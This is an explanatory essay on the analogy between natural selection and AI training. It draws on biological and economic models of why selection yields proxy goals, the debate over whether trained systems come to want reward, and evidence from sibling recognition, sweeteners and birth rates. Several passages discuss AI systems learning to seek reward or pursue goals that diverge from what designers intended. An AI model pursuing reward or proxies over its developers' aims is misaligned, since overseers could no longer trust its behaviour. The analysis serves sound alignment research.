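Biologists have long disputed whether fitness is a goal. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, distinguishes whether selection tends to maximise something from whether it produces individuals who act as if they maximised something. The answers can differ, as they do for the trees. Their spread lowers average fitness, yet each tree leaves more offspring than a bush would in its place, as if it had chosen the best strategy available given its neighbours. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* describes the general rule. An individual's fitness depends on both its own strategy and the one already common, and a common strategy is stable if no rare alternative would spread faster against it.

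Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist, has spent much of his career trying to give the second idea a rigorous basis. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, he sets out to link the equations for gene frequencies to those for an individual choosing the best option. An exact link would justify the common practice in biology of working out the best strategy for an animal and then predicting that the animal will follow it. Some population geneticists hold that selection maximises nothing. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, Grafen attributes their view to a misunderstanding of what fitness maximisation means.

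The philosopher of biology Sahotra Sarkar is not convinced. He argues in *Formal Darwinism* that when a type's success depends on how common it is, average fitness typically isn't maximal, and probably nothing closely related to it is either. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) concede that other quantities, such as offspring number, correctly predict changes in gene frequencies in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. But they defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that the study of social behaviour could hardly do without.

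In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha, also a philosopher, examined the habit of treating evolved things as agents. According to Wilson's review, Okasha thinks it is often reasonable to treat an organism this way, for instance to describe a cactus as pursuing survival by means of its spines, but treating natural selection itself as an agent more often causes confusion. Even for organisms, he requires "unity of purpose", meaning that an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to its fitness. In some flowering plants this unity breaks down, because genes in the mitochondria make the plant's male parts sterile. Sterility helps those genes reach future generations, but it makes no sense as a goal of the plant. Okasha concludes that theory gives no general guarantee that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to show case by case that a trait is well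 adapted. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, in plants as in people, which makes it hard to say when an organism stops counting as an agent.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, criticizes Okasha for neglecting what the agent concept is for. A biologist who wants to know the best value of a trait must first specify whose goal the trait serves, and can then test the resulting prediction without believing that any real trait is perfect. Gardner values Fisher's theorem because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal. A version that allows for interactions between relatives replaces fitness with inclusive fitness. Jonathan Birch, in *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), likewise separates the decision to study organisms as designs from the claim that they come close to optimizing inclusive fitness, and he is sceptical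 of that claim.

None of this settles what humans want. A cactus can fit Grafen's description perfectly without wanting anything, and a person can fit it by wanting food and friends in an environment where those led to descendants. The failure of maximisation in some models also doesn't refute the claim that humans miss evolution's criterion, because the argument about AI requires only that variants which leave more copies tend to spread.

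### Traits, molecules and the farmer's standard

In January 2026, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* made a different objection, that defenders of the argument misdescribe what gets copied. "Gene" can mean a unit of heredity, as in Mendel's experiments with peas, or a stretch of DNA. If selection favoured organisms for making as many DNA molecules as possible, animals could easily raise their fitness by storing extra copies of the genome in every cell. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. The criterion for selection is the spread of heritable traits, so the essay argues that people who want to pass on their traits already want something very close to it. It adds that most people want a future with many people like themselves in it.

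The point about molecules is correct, and it answers the complaint that people don't care about DNA. Gardner argues that biologists sometimes mean a physical piece of DNA when they speak of a gene's interests, since only a particular piece can have come from the mother. But he still takes that piece's interest to be inclusive fitness, and extra copies in a blood cell would leave no descendants.

The claim about what people want is weaker. Inclusive fitness weights other people by relatedness, and a stranger's relatedness is about zero no matter how similar the stranger is. Someone who gives all her money to strangers' children may help create a future full of people like herself without making her own genetic variants more common relative to anyone else's. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the number of babies people have is easy to measure, and is far better than chance but far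 below the maximum. He would probably call an AI misaligned if it did this well on its training signal, although he thinks the analogy is bad.

The choice of definition matters most in conditions that have never occurred. In *The Standard Analogy*, Zack Davis's dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist predicts that people who could move their minds onto computers would abandon DNA, breaking the last link between their values and fitness. This is less obviously a failure if the criterion is the spread of traits by any means. Past selection gives no evidence for choosing between the two definitions, because traits and DNA were always passed on together, just as doors and redness always appeared together in the maze. Machine learning has an advantage here, because a reward function is code that engineers can often run on a new situation to see the score.

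Davis's optimist compares natural selection to farmers breeding cows. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, although someone could insist that they are "really" breeding them for fitness, since the cows they favour are the ones that leave calves. If we describe natural selection the same way, it shaped humans to mate, hunt, gather, acquire allies and avoid disease. People still do much of this, so the human case looks more like training for something and getting it.

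This is a fair correction to the picture of humans as having desires unrelated to what selection favoured. But the farmer wanted more milk before any cow gave it, whereas we compile the list for humans by looking at how they turned out. A commenter on Sotala's essay wondered how such a description could ever make a false prediction. The best answer the commenter could offer was that people might have stopped valuing those things when their environment changed, and mostly haven't. The list also leaves out how much weight each item had, which depended on its effect on fitness. Selection favoured hunting only up to the point where the risks reduced the number of descendants by more than the meat increased it. A person can have every desire on the list and still trade them off in ways that selection would have disfavoured.

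### Criterion, intention and learned goal in AI

The farmer has an aim that exists apart from the breeding, and so do AI developers. Imagine a company that rewards a chatbot for users' approval because it wants the chatbot to do users good. The chatbot might learn any of several goals:

| Learned goal | Matches the training criterion (approval)? | Matches the intended goal (the user's good)? |
|---|---|---|
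| Users' approval | Yes | No |
| The user's good | No | Yes |
| Long answers | No | No |

Evolution has no counterpart to the last column, so "humans are misaligned with evolution" can mean only that what people pursue differs from what natural selection favored. For the chatbot, such a difference may be good or bad. If it learned to pursue the user's good, it departed from the criterion it was trained on, just as humans did, but the company would be very happy with the result.

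People on both sides of the debate sometimes treat the goal that designers intend as if it were the criterion that training selects on. Sotala compares training an AI to care about human values with selecting humans to care about their offspring. But engineers have no way to score caring about human values, so they score answers. One commenter observed that if we redescribe evolution as selecting for particular traits, we should also redescribe AI developers as selecting for models that get good metrics on a training set. On the other side, Soares claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This may well be true, but it compares goodness, which designers want, with fitness, which selection scored. The human case doesn't show how well a reward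 can capture goodness, so the comparison could be too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough.

### Whether systems come to want reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained by reward need not want reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, and argued that reinforcement learning would not usually produce such agents.

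His reason is the job that reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods he had in mind, the update after an action is

Δθ = η × R × ∇ ln π

where π is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed and η is the step size. The reward appears only as a multiplier on the change. The network need not receive R as an input or contain any representation of it.

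Turner imagines a robot that is rewarded when someone presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". If the robot later realizes that it could get reward by pressing the button itself, it still has reason not to if it cares about trash, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash in the can. On this view, reward is a tool for shaping the agent rather than a description of what it should value, and the designer's task is to find out which values a given schedule of rewards produces.

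Turner cites evolution as a counterexample to the idea that selecting for something produces a mind that pursues it. The human case therefore counts against both the prediction that AI systems will want what their makers reward and the prediction that they will inevitably take control of their reward signal.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from Gwern, another pseudonymous writer on machine learning, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some programs plan explicitly. For example, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, looks ahead through possible moves and picks those it predicts will lead to a win. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting his essay to methods like REINFORCE that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world to plan with.

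Part of the disagreement is over the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes success metrics, which determine how feedback changes an agent, from target states, which the agent acts to bring about. Reward is a success metric for the training algorithm. Whether it also becomes a target state for the trained system depends on that system, not on how reinforcement learning is defined.

A stronger objection to Turner's conclusion starts from his own account of the mechanism. He had argued that an agent would acquire other values before it could think about reward. But a language model reads about rewards, graders and AI training in its first stage of learning, before any reinforcement begins. If it then reasons "the grader will probably reward this" on its way to a successful answer, reinforcement strengthens that thought along with everything else that led to the answer. The thought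 is also useful on every task, unlike "grab the trash", which helps on only one. Turner has since accepted that his argument about timing fails for language models and that reward-seeking is more likely than he believed in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

The same reply exposes a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Early humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not favour thoughts about it. A language model has concepts of its reward and, to some extent, of what its designers want before reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen either concept.

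## Why selection produces proxies

A small group of economists has modelled when selection would produce people who want only descendants, and who treat food, sex and status just as ways of getting them, if early humans had had a concept of genetic fitness. In most of their models it doesn't, because a creature that also enjoys food for its own sake leaves more descendants than one that wants only descendants.

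The economists' models go further than the maze with the red doors, where the training rewards did not distinguish redness from doors. In these models, selection distinguishes between the two kinds of creature and favours the one with the proxy. This is the kind of mechanism that the "usually will" version of the argument needs, if it also operates in machine learning.

Economists describe what someone wants with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The person picks the action with the highest expected number. In evolutionary models, economists often describe nature as choosing the individual's utility function, much as the owner of a firm designs a contract for a manager. This is shorthand for selection among utility functions that arise by mutation. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why selection doesn't fix every action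 in advance. It could if the best place to find each food never changed, but food moves around faster than genes change, so individuals do better if they can act on what they see. The individual has no long record of what helped its ancestors to reproduce, but a utility function can supply one.

### Too few children to learn from

Suppose a mother wants surviving children and nothing else, and has to find out which of two diets is better for them. A child survives with probability 0.6 on the first diet and 0.5 on the second. If she raises five children on each, more children survive on the first diet only 50 per cent of the time. The diets tie 24 per cent of the time, and the worse diet has more survivors 26 per cent of the time. If she tosses a coin after a tie, she chooses the better diet 62 per cent of the time, and by then she has raised ten children. To be right 95 per cent of the time,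 she would need about 130 children on each diet.

Now suppose she also likes the taste of some nutrient that helps children survive. To keep the numbers the same, let 60 per cent of meals on the first diet contain it and 50 per cent on the second. She still needs about 130 trials of each diet, but each trial is now one meal, so at three meals a day she can tell the diets apart in under three months. She has no way of checking that the nutrient matters, but she inherited a taste for it because people who liked less useful things left fewer children.

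Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, calls this a small-sample problem. In his model, an individual chooses many times between two options whose results are unknown at first. Each choice yields some amount to consume, and each amount brings offspring at a certain average rate. If the individual's utility from an amount reflects the rate of offspring it brings, a simple rule of thumb based on that utility maximizes expected offspring without the individual having to count them. Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) adds that, conversely, any rule that does best whatever the options turn out to be must behave as if it used this utility function.

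Animals can learn quickly when feedback is frequent. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two options that gave rewards with unknown probabilities. The birds came within 5 per cent of the best possible result.

Robson and Robalino give an even simpler case. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these odds reversed. An individual who tries each option once and then commits to the one that did better, tossing a coin after a tie, picks B a third of the time, while someone born preferring A always picks A. Those born preferring A average 1.67 offspring from their final choice, and the experimenters average 1.56. If both groups start out equally large, the group born preferring A is more than 30 times as large as the other after 50 generations.

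All this assumes that the link between the proxy and offspring stays the same. While the link holds, Robson's individual eats just as someone who wanted descendants and was perfectly informed would, so selection does not favor replacing the taste for food with a wish for children.

### Tastes that correct mistakes

A creature might have another reason to like food, even if it faced only one decision and had no chance to learn by trial and error. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an animal that can accept an option, such as eating a steak, or reject it. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It does not see p and q directly, only signals from which it estimates them. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. Mutation can also attach a utility y to the act of eating itself, so the animal eats when

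y + (estimate of p − estimate of q) > 0

An animal with y = 0 cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is best only if p and q really are equal on average in the cases where the animal believes them to be equal. In general, the best y satisfies

E(p − q | estimated difference = −y) = 0

where E is the average over all the cases that fit the condition. In words, the animal should be undecided exactly when a perfect reasoner with the same signals would be. If it tends to underrate eating in close cases, a taste for eating corrects the error.

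In one example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the animal does not know this. Its estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1, so on average it overrates going without. An animal that cares only about success achieves it 50 per cent of the time. Adding a taste for eating, with y at its best value of 1/3, raises this to 52.5 per cent. An animal that knew q would reach 55.6 per cent, so the taste recovers a little under half of the success lost by not knowing q.

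To explain why selection doesn't give the animal better beliefs instead, Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the animal has to use one rule for turning every kind of signal into an estimate. They defend this as a simplified version of a real limit. Selection can easily make carrots taste slightly better, and it will favour the change if carrot-eaters do well, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take vastly more trial and error. They add that a summary of what people now know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do. People also can't learn within one lifetime that famine may follow many generations of plenty.

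On this account, urges should be strongest where a creature's own judgement is least reliable, so how much we like something does not measure how important it is. A creature that likes sex and can see that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. Unreliable judgement may also be why nobody can go without blinking for long. Samuelson and Swinkels apply the same reasoning to snakes and mushrooms. Suppose a swamp with poisonous snakes kills one visitor in a thousand and gives the others no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand and makes the rest very sick. The mushroom is more dangerous, but people who eat it usually survive and learn not to eat it again, while people who survive the swamp have no bad experience to learn from. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when someone says the swamp has none.

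Better information generally reduces the need for such corrections. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the animal sees exactly how valuable eating is, but this value varies over more than twice as wide a range in one setting as in another. This information is worth more in the wider-range setting, where the best y is 1/8, compared with 3/8 in the other. But they also construct a case in which the only correction applies to the choice the animal is better informed about.

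Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, an unpublished draft, measure the same trade-off more exactly. The individual decides how much of something to do, for instance how much fat to eat, and the best amount depends on conditions that nobody sees fully. Past selection has left one estimate of the best amount, s, and the individual's own observations supply another, t. If the loss in offspring grows with the square of the error, and the errors in s and t are independent and follow bell curves, the best choice is a weighted average of the two:

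x = λs + (1 − λ)t

Here λ is the share of the total precision that belongs to the inherited estimate. The individual does not know s, so it cannot calculate this average. It will make the right choice anyway if its utility function is

U = offspring − λ/(1 − λ) × (x − s)²

The second term works as a built-in liking for amounts near s. Suppose the inherited estimate is 10 and the individual's own is 20:

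| Precision of inherited estimate relative to own | λ | Weight of the built-in liking | Amount chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | 0.75 | 3 | 12.5 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 1 | 15 |
| One ninth as high | 0.1 | 0.11 | 19 |

Rayo and Robson prove a more general version for several actions at once. They assume that each action has diminishing returns, that conditions which favour one action favour the others, and that doing more of one never makes another less worthwhile. The best choices then follow from a utility function that adds a separate term for each action to the number of offspring. They also show that a utility function of offspring alone is almost never optimal for an individual who lacks the inherited information.

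Rayo and Robson also considered other designs. Individuals born knowing s could want only offspring. Individuals whose tastes adjusted in full detail to everything they observed would be automata that just felt an urge to do the right thing. Rayo and Robson think neither design describes humans, but they accept that all these designs would lead to the same choices, and that the human one may be a historical accident. Their model shows that proxies are a good solution to the problem, but not that selection had to use them.

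In both models, people also still want descendants. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, success always has a utility of 1, and they note that removing this utility would only do harm. Rayo and Robson's utility function has offspring as its first term. The models therefore describe someone who wants children but would give up a small chance of another child for a better dinner, not someone who doesn't care about children at all. To get that result, we would have to add something else, such as the fact that our ancestors could not represent fitness. People who cite humans as an example of minds that don't care about the selection criterion at all can't rely on these two models alone.

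### Simulations that select the reward

Even a creature with perfect information might not have time to work out what follows from it. Robson compares utility to how the chess computer Deep Blue scores positions. Only checkmate wins, but the program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the resulting position partly by the pieces left. Utility also leaves selection with less to specify. Someone choosing between two of 100 kinds of meal could face 4,950 different pairs, but selection can attach one number to each meal instead of fixing the right choice for each pair.

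Computer scientists have tested the idea in simulations. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built an artificial world in which natural selection provided the only feedback. Each creature inherited a network that evaluated its situation, so selection could change what the creatures found rewarding. A second network chose the creature's actions, and during its life the creature adjusted this network to get better evaluations from the first. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than those that did only one. *Learning and evolution*, a later review, suggests that an inherited evaluator helps because a creature's senses supply a great deal of information throughout its life but reveal only very indirectly how well it is doing.

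Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the best reward directly. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water. These locations change between lives but stay fixed within each life, which lasts 75,000 steps. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each such step adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent starts out knowing none of this and learns from its rewards by trial and error.

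Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions led to higher fitness than the best one based on hunger alone, and all of them penalised thirst when the agent was hungry. The best penalty was only 0.04, the difference between the two values in the top row. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent spent far more of its life free of thirst but ended up with lower fitness.

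This resembles what the economists found. The best reward still gives by far the most weight to what counts towards fitness, and the proxy is a small addition. The proxy's usefulness also depends on how long the agent lives. With unlimited experience, this learning method finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it receives, so an agent rewarded only for eating should eventually learn to drink as well. The thirst penalty helps because the agent has to learn to drink within its lifetime.

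Engineers can use this result directly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. Bratman, Singh and colleagues say in *Strong Mitigation* that this partly makes up for limited computing power. In such cases the designer chooses the difference deliberately, but it could become harmful if someone gives the agent more computing power or a longer life without changing the reward.

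### When everyone shares the same risk

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, draft of November 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which selection favours individuals who succeed less often than they could. Many copies of an AI agent each choose between pursuing an assigned task and following a rule of conduct. Within a generation, the environment rewards the same action for every copy. It rewards pursuing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce.

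A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if all the copies do this, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of the copies takes the task action, and each successful copy leaves m copies, the long-run growth rate is

ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 0.8, so the copies do best when they divide in the same proportions as the rewards. With m = 2, the figures are:

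| Share taking the task action | Success rate of a copy | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Dies out |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.16 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |

Brennan and colleagues compare this to an investor who spreads money over several assets. They say the best split can change if the copies do not share the same risk, or if the wrong action isn't fatal. Simple arithmetic shows both effects. If the environment picked the rewarded action separately for each copy, a population that always chose the task would grow by a factor of 1.6 per generation, while one that split 80/20 would grow by only 1.36. If the wrong action left one copy instead of none, always choosing the task would again be best, even with the risk shared.

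The results of biological models also depend on such details. Robson and Robalino recount a dispute over whether selection makes people more averse to risks they share with others than to private ones. The difference disappears in one continuous-time model where birth and death rates don't depend on age. It generally returns when the rates do depend on age, though not always in the same direction. Robson and Robalino also report laboratory experiments in which people treated shared risks differently, even when they shared them only with others in the room.

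Shared risk explains why an individual might not maximize its own success, but it does not create a proxy in the sense of the other models. The 80/20 split is exactly what selection favours over many generations. An observer who thought selection favoured maximizing each individual's expected offspring would wrongly conclude that the population had fallen short.

Brennan and colleagues use the model to compare ways of settling conflicts between a task and a rule. An agent that gives each a fixed weight becomes almost certain to choose the task as the task's value rises, even in situations where people never reward that choice. An agent that keeps count of what people reward in each situation eventually matches their judgements. Later training that rewards only the task can undo this, but it takes longer when the agent has had more experience. They also ran experiments with small neural networks,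 but caution that these do not show that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models.

### Which causes operate in AI training

Shared risk has little to do with ordinary reinforcement learning. Gradient descent on expected reward averages over many trials, and one bad trial doesn't wipe out the network. In the 80/20 example it would push the agent towards always choosing the task. Next-word prediction does lead to matching, but for a different reason. If one word follows a phrase 80 per cent of the time and another follows it 20 per cent of the time, the average loss of a model that gives the first word probability f is

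−(0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f))

The loss is the growth rate above with its sign reversed, apart from the constant ln m, so it is lowest at f = 0.8. A language model can match frequencies in this way even though none of its ancestors died out.

Selection among finished models is closer to the biological case. If a company withdraws a model after one serious violation, it removes every copy at once. Companies also choose which models to build on partly by their test scores, and Eicher (2026) simulated this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has separate effects on the model's test score and on the world. In one version, a cluster of beneficial beliefs and a cluster of harmful ones raise the score equally on average. When the harmful cluster supplied 10 per cent of the initial pool, about 32 per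 cent of the beliefs in the final population were harmful and raised the score. The 32 per cent also includes harmful beliefs from outside the cluster, so the rise is probably smaller than it looks. In a simpler version, stricter selection made little difference to the outcome, but a closer correlation between scores and real effects made a large difference. This is the problem of the red doors in a population, and it doesn't require ignorance, rare feedback or limited computation on the part of the models.

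Rare feedback is a problem in only some kinds of AI training. A system learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, while one that works for hours on a program may get a single reward at the end. The second case is more like the mother's position, except that engineers can run the task thousands of times. Rare feedback will remain a problem as systems become more capable, because people will give them longer tasks. Engineers often respond by rewarding intermediate steps, such as passing a test of one part of the program. This puts a proxy into the training criterion, where people can at least inspect it.

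The small-sample argument also depends on the individual doing the learning. Robson's individual needs to enjoy eating because otherwise it would have nothing to learn from. During gradient descent, the training program does the learning, and it has the reward for every trial whether or not the network wants anything. The argument therefore applies more directly to a system that keeps learning by itself after training ends.

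Every AI system has limited computing power, and adding more removes the constraint only for problems up to a certain size. But a system that uses a shortcut to save computation need not value the shortcut for its own sake. A chess program that counts pieces will still give up its queen if it can see a forced checkmate, because it uses the count only to estimate its chances of winning. The agent in the grid is different because its thirst penalty is part of the reward and would remain there however far ahead the agent could see. So it matters whether training stores a useful shortcut as a belief about what leads to success or as something the system values in itself.

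In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, animals acquire tastes because selection can change a taste much more easily than a belief. Gradient descent doesn't obviously change goals more easily than beliefs. It computes a slope for every parameter, whether that parameter contributes to the network's knowledge or to its goals, and a language model has already learned a great deal from text before anyone rewards it for anything. In Rayo and Robson's terms, the system's own information has become very precise, so the weight on built-in likings that would best serve the training criterion is close to zero. This makes AI systems less likely to acquire proxies for the reason animals did, and the more a system knows, the less likely it is.

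But the formula gives the weight that selection would favour for an individual with a given amount of information. An individual that already has a built-in liking does not lose it by learning more. In the first row of the table of inherited estimates, the liking has a weight of 3 and the individual chooses 12.5. If it later learns for certain that the best amount is 20, it still chooses 12.5, because its utility function has not changed, though it now knows how many fewer offspring it will have as a result. Further selection would reduce the weight, as would further training in a network, provided the training included situations in which the liking lowered the reward. Much therefore depends on whether a system gains its knowledge while the criterion is still shaping it or only afterwards. People, for example, learned what sugar does to the body long after selection had given them a taste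 for it.

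## How far humans have departed from genetic fitness

People can keep responding to a proxy after they learn that it no longer tracks what it used to. Rayo and Robson derived this for an imaginary eater with fixed tastes. Psychologists have found something similar in how people treat their siblings, and have roughly identified the cues involved.

### How people recognise siblings

Relatedness matters to fitness because helping a sibling can spread shared genes, while having children with one tends to produce unhealthy offspring, since relatives often carry the same harmful variants. But people can't see relatedness directly. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposed that they unconsciously estimate it from two cues that were reliable in the ancestral environment. One is seeing your mother care for a newborn, who would very probably have been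 your sibling. Younger siblings can't use this cue for older ones, so they rely on how long they lived together while growing up. A child could not learn from experience which cues to trust, because checking a cue would require already knowing who the child's relatives were.

Lieberman and colleagues tested the idea with questionnaires from more than 600 people, most of them young adults. Some reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. Others rated their disgust at the thought of sex with a sibling, or how wrong they found incest between a brother and sister they didn't know. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with years of living with a sibling before age 18. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

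| Response | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Favours and willingness to donate a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Years of living together mattered only for people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn. They needed about 14 to 18 years with the sibling to become as helpful and as averse to incest as people who had seen this care. Lieberman and colleagues did not ask what anyone remembered seeing. They assumed that people had seen it if they had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain that they shared a mother. They also warn that the results are correlations, so other cues that closely track these two could explain them.

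People's beliefs about their relatedness made less difference. Those who had lived with a sibling for longer helped that sibling more and felt a stronger aversion to sex with them, even when they thought the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise concludes that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does.

These cues can mislead when unrelated children grow up together. In Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective settlements, children of about the same age used to live together in children's houses. In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher reported that, of 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim, none was between two people who had spent their first six years in the same group without a break. In Taiwan, some families adopted a small girl and raised her alongside the son she would later marry, a custom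 called minor marriage. Summarising the findings from such cases, Lieberman and colleagues report lower rates of marriage or fewer children within marriage, and more divorce and infidelity.

Aversion may not be the whole explanation. Families often gave adopted brides a low status, which could also have harmed the marriages. When the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutzim, many remembered indifference or attraction to members of their group rather than disgust. Avoidance reduced the fitness of Taiwanese couples, who had fewer children as a result, but someone from a kibbutz could marry a person from another group and have just as many.

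The kibbutz result was also predictable. Edvard Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, proposed in 1891 that growing up together weakens sexual attraction, and settlers founded the first kibbutz in 1910. His hypothesis therefore implied the result before anyone had tried raising children this way. This counts against the strongest version of the evolution argument, which holds that nobody can predict what a mind shaped by selection will do in new conditions. The prediction was possible because Westermarck had a good idea of the cue, but engineers usually don't know which cues a network relies on.

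### Sweetness without sugar

Sweet taste can go wrong in a simpler way, because the tongue's sugar receptor also responds to sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, so about 60 milligrams can replace the 35 grams of sugar in a can of cola. Cats, whose ancestors lived on meat, lack a working version of the receptor and are indifferent to sweetness, as we would expect if selection maintains the taste only where it leads to useful food.

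The gut, like the tongue, can detect sugar. In an experiment published in 2020, Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice first drank similar amounts of both, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Cells in the gut respond to glucose but not to the sweetener, and they signal the brain. When the researchers silenced this pathway, the mice no longer developed the preference. Mice therefore have a second proxy that partly corrects the first. Researchers know less about how much this pathway influences what people choose to eat.

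The effect of sweeteners on fitness is also less clear than their effect on nutrition. A forager who filled up on sucralose would starve, but most people who drink diet cola already get more calories than they need, and replacing some sugar may do them a little good. Sugar does much of its damage through diabetes and heart disease, which often appear after people have had children. So our diet shows that what tastes good can differ from what nourishes us, but it is little evidence that people leave fewer descendants as a result.

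### Traps for other animals

Biologists call it an "evolutionary trap" when animals prefer something harmful because their environment has changed and a formerly reliable cue now misleads them. Mayflies, for example, find water by the polarised light reflected from its surface. Dry asphalt reflects similar light, sometimes more strongly than water, so mayflies lay eggs on roads, where the eggs die. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which have the colour and bumpy texture of a female but are much larger.

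A butterfly population in Nevada died out after evolving to depend on a plant that cattle ranchers had introduced. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan, who had studied the population for decades, reported the case in 2018. Caterpillars survived better on the new plant, a plantain, than on their traditional host, and over the years the butterflies evolved to lay all their eggs on it. When the ranchers removed the cattle in 2005, grass grew up around the plantains and shaded them, and the butterflies could not survive the cooler conditions. The population might have survived if some females had still used the old host. At every step, selection had favoured the butterflies that left more offspring under the conditions of the time, regardless of what the ranchers would do later.

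These cases extend the "can" version of the evolution argument to many species. We can't infer from them how often traps occur, because biologists look for traps and write up the ones they find, while rats, pigeons and many other animals do well in cities. The male beetle presumably mistakes the bottle for a female, whereas a couple who use contraception know what it does and use it anyway. The couple is the more relevant case for the worry about highly capable AI, because better information would not change their behaviour.

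### What birth rates measure

Family size is the usual evidence that people have departed from genetic fitness. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2024) defines this rate as the average number of live births women would have if they lived through their reproductive years and gave birth at the current rate for each age. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, more than half of all countries and areas are below 2.1 births per woman, the figure people usually give for a stable population.

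The UN's 2024 edition was still the latest in October 2026, but newer birth registrations suggest that its fertility figures are too high. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They estimate that the world needs 2.20 births per woman to replace each generation, because many girls in poor countries still die young and more boys than girls are born. The UN projected 2.23 for 2026. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick calculate at most 2.19, a difference they accept is within measurement error. Their figures for 2025 include 1.51 in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. According to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the UN's central projection has the world falling below replacement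 about two decades from now.

None of this shows that people today leave fewer surviving children than their ancestors did. The human population grew very slowly for most of its history, so the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who lived to become parents. If she had six children, about four died young or had no children of their own. Nearly all children survive today, so a woman who has two leaves about as many surviving children as she did.

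Food and medicine have increased the number of surviving children people could have. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, rejected contraception and had access to modern medicine, and around 1950 their married women had borne more than ten children each. Differences in family size compound quickly. If a woman has five daughters, and every daughter in each generation also has five, she has 625 female descendants in the fourth generation, compared with one if each woman has a single daughter. By this comparison, most people have only a small fraction of the descendants that food and medicine would allow.

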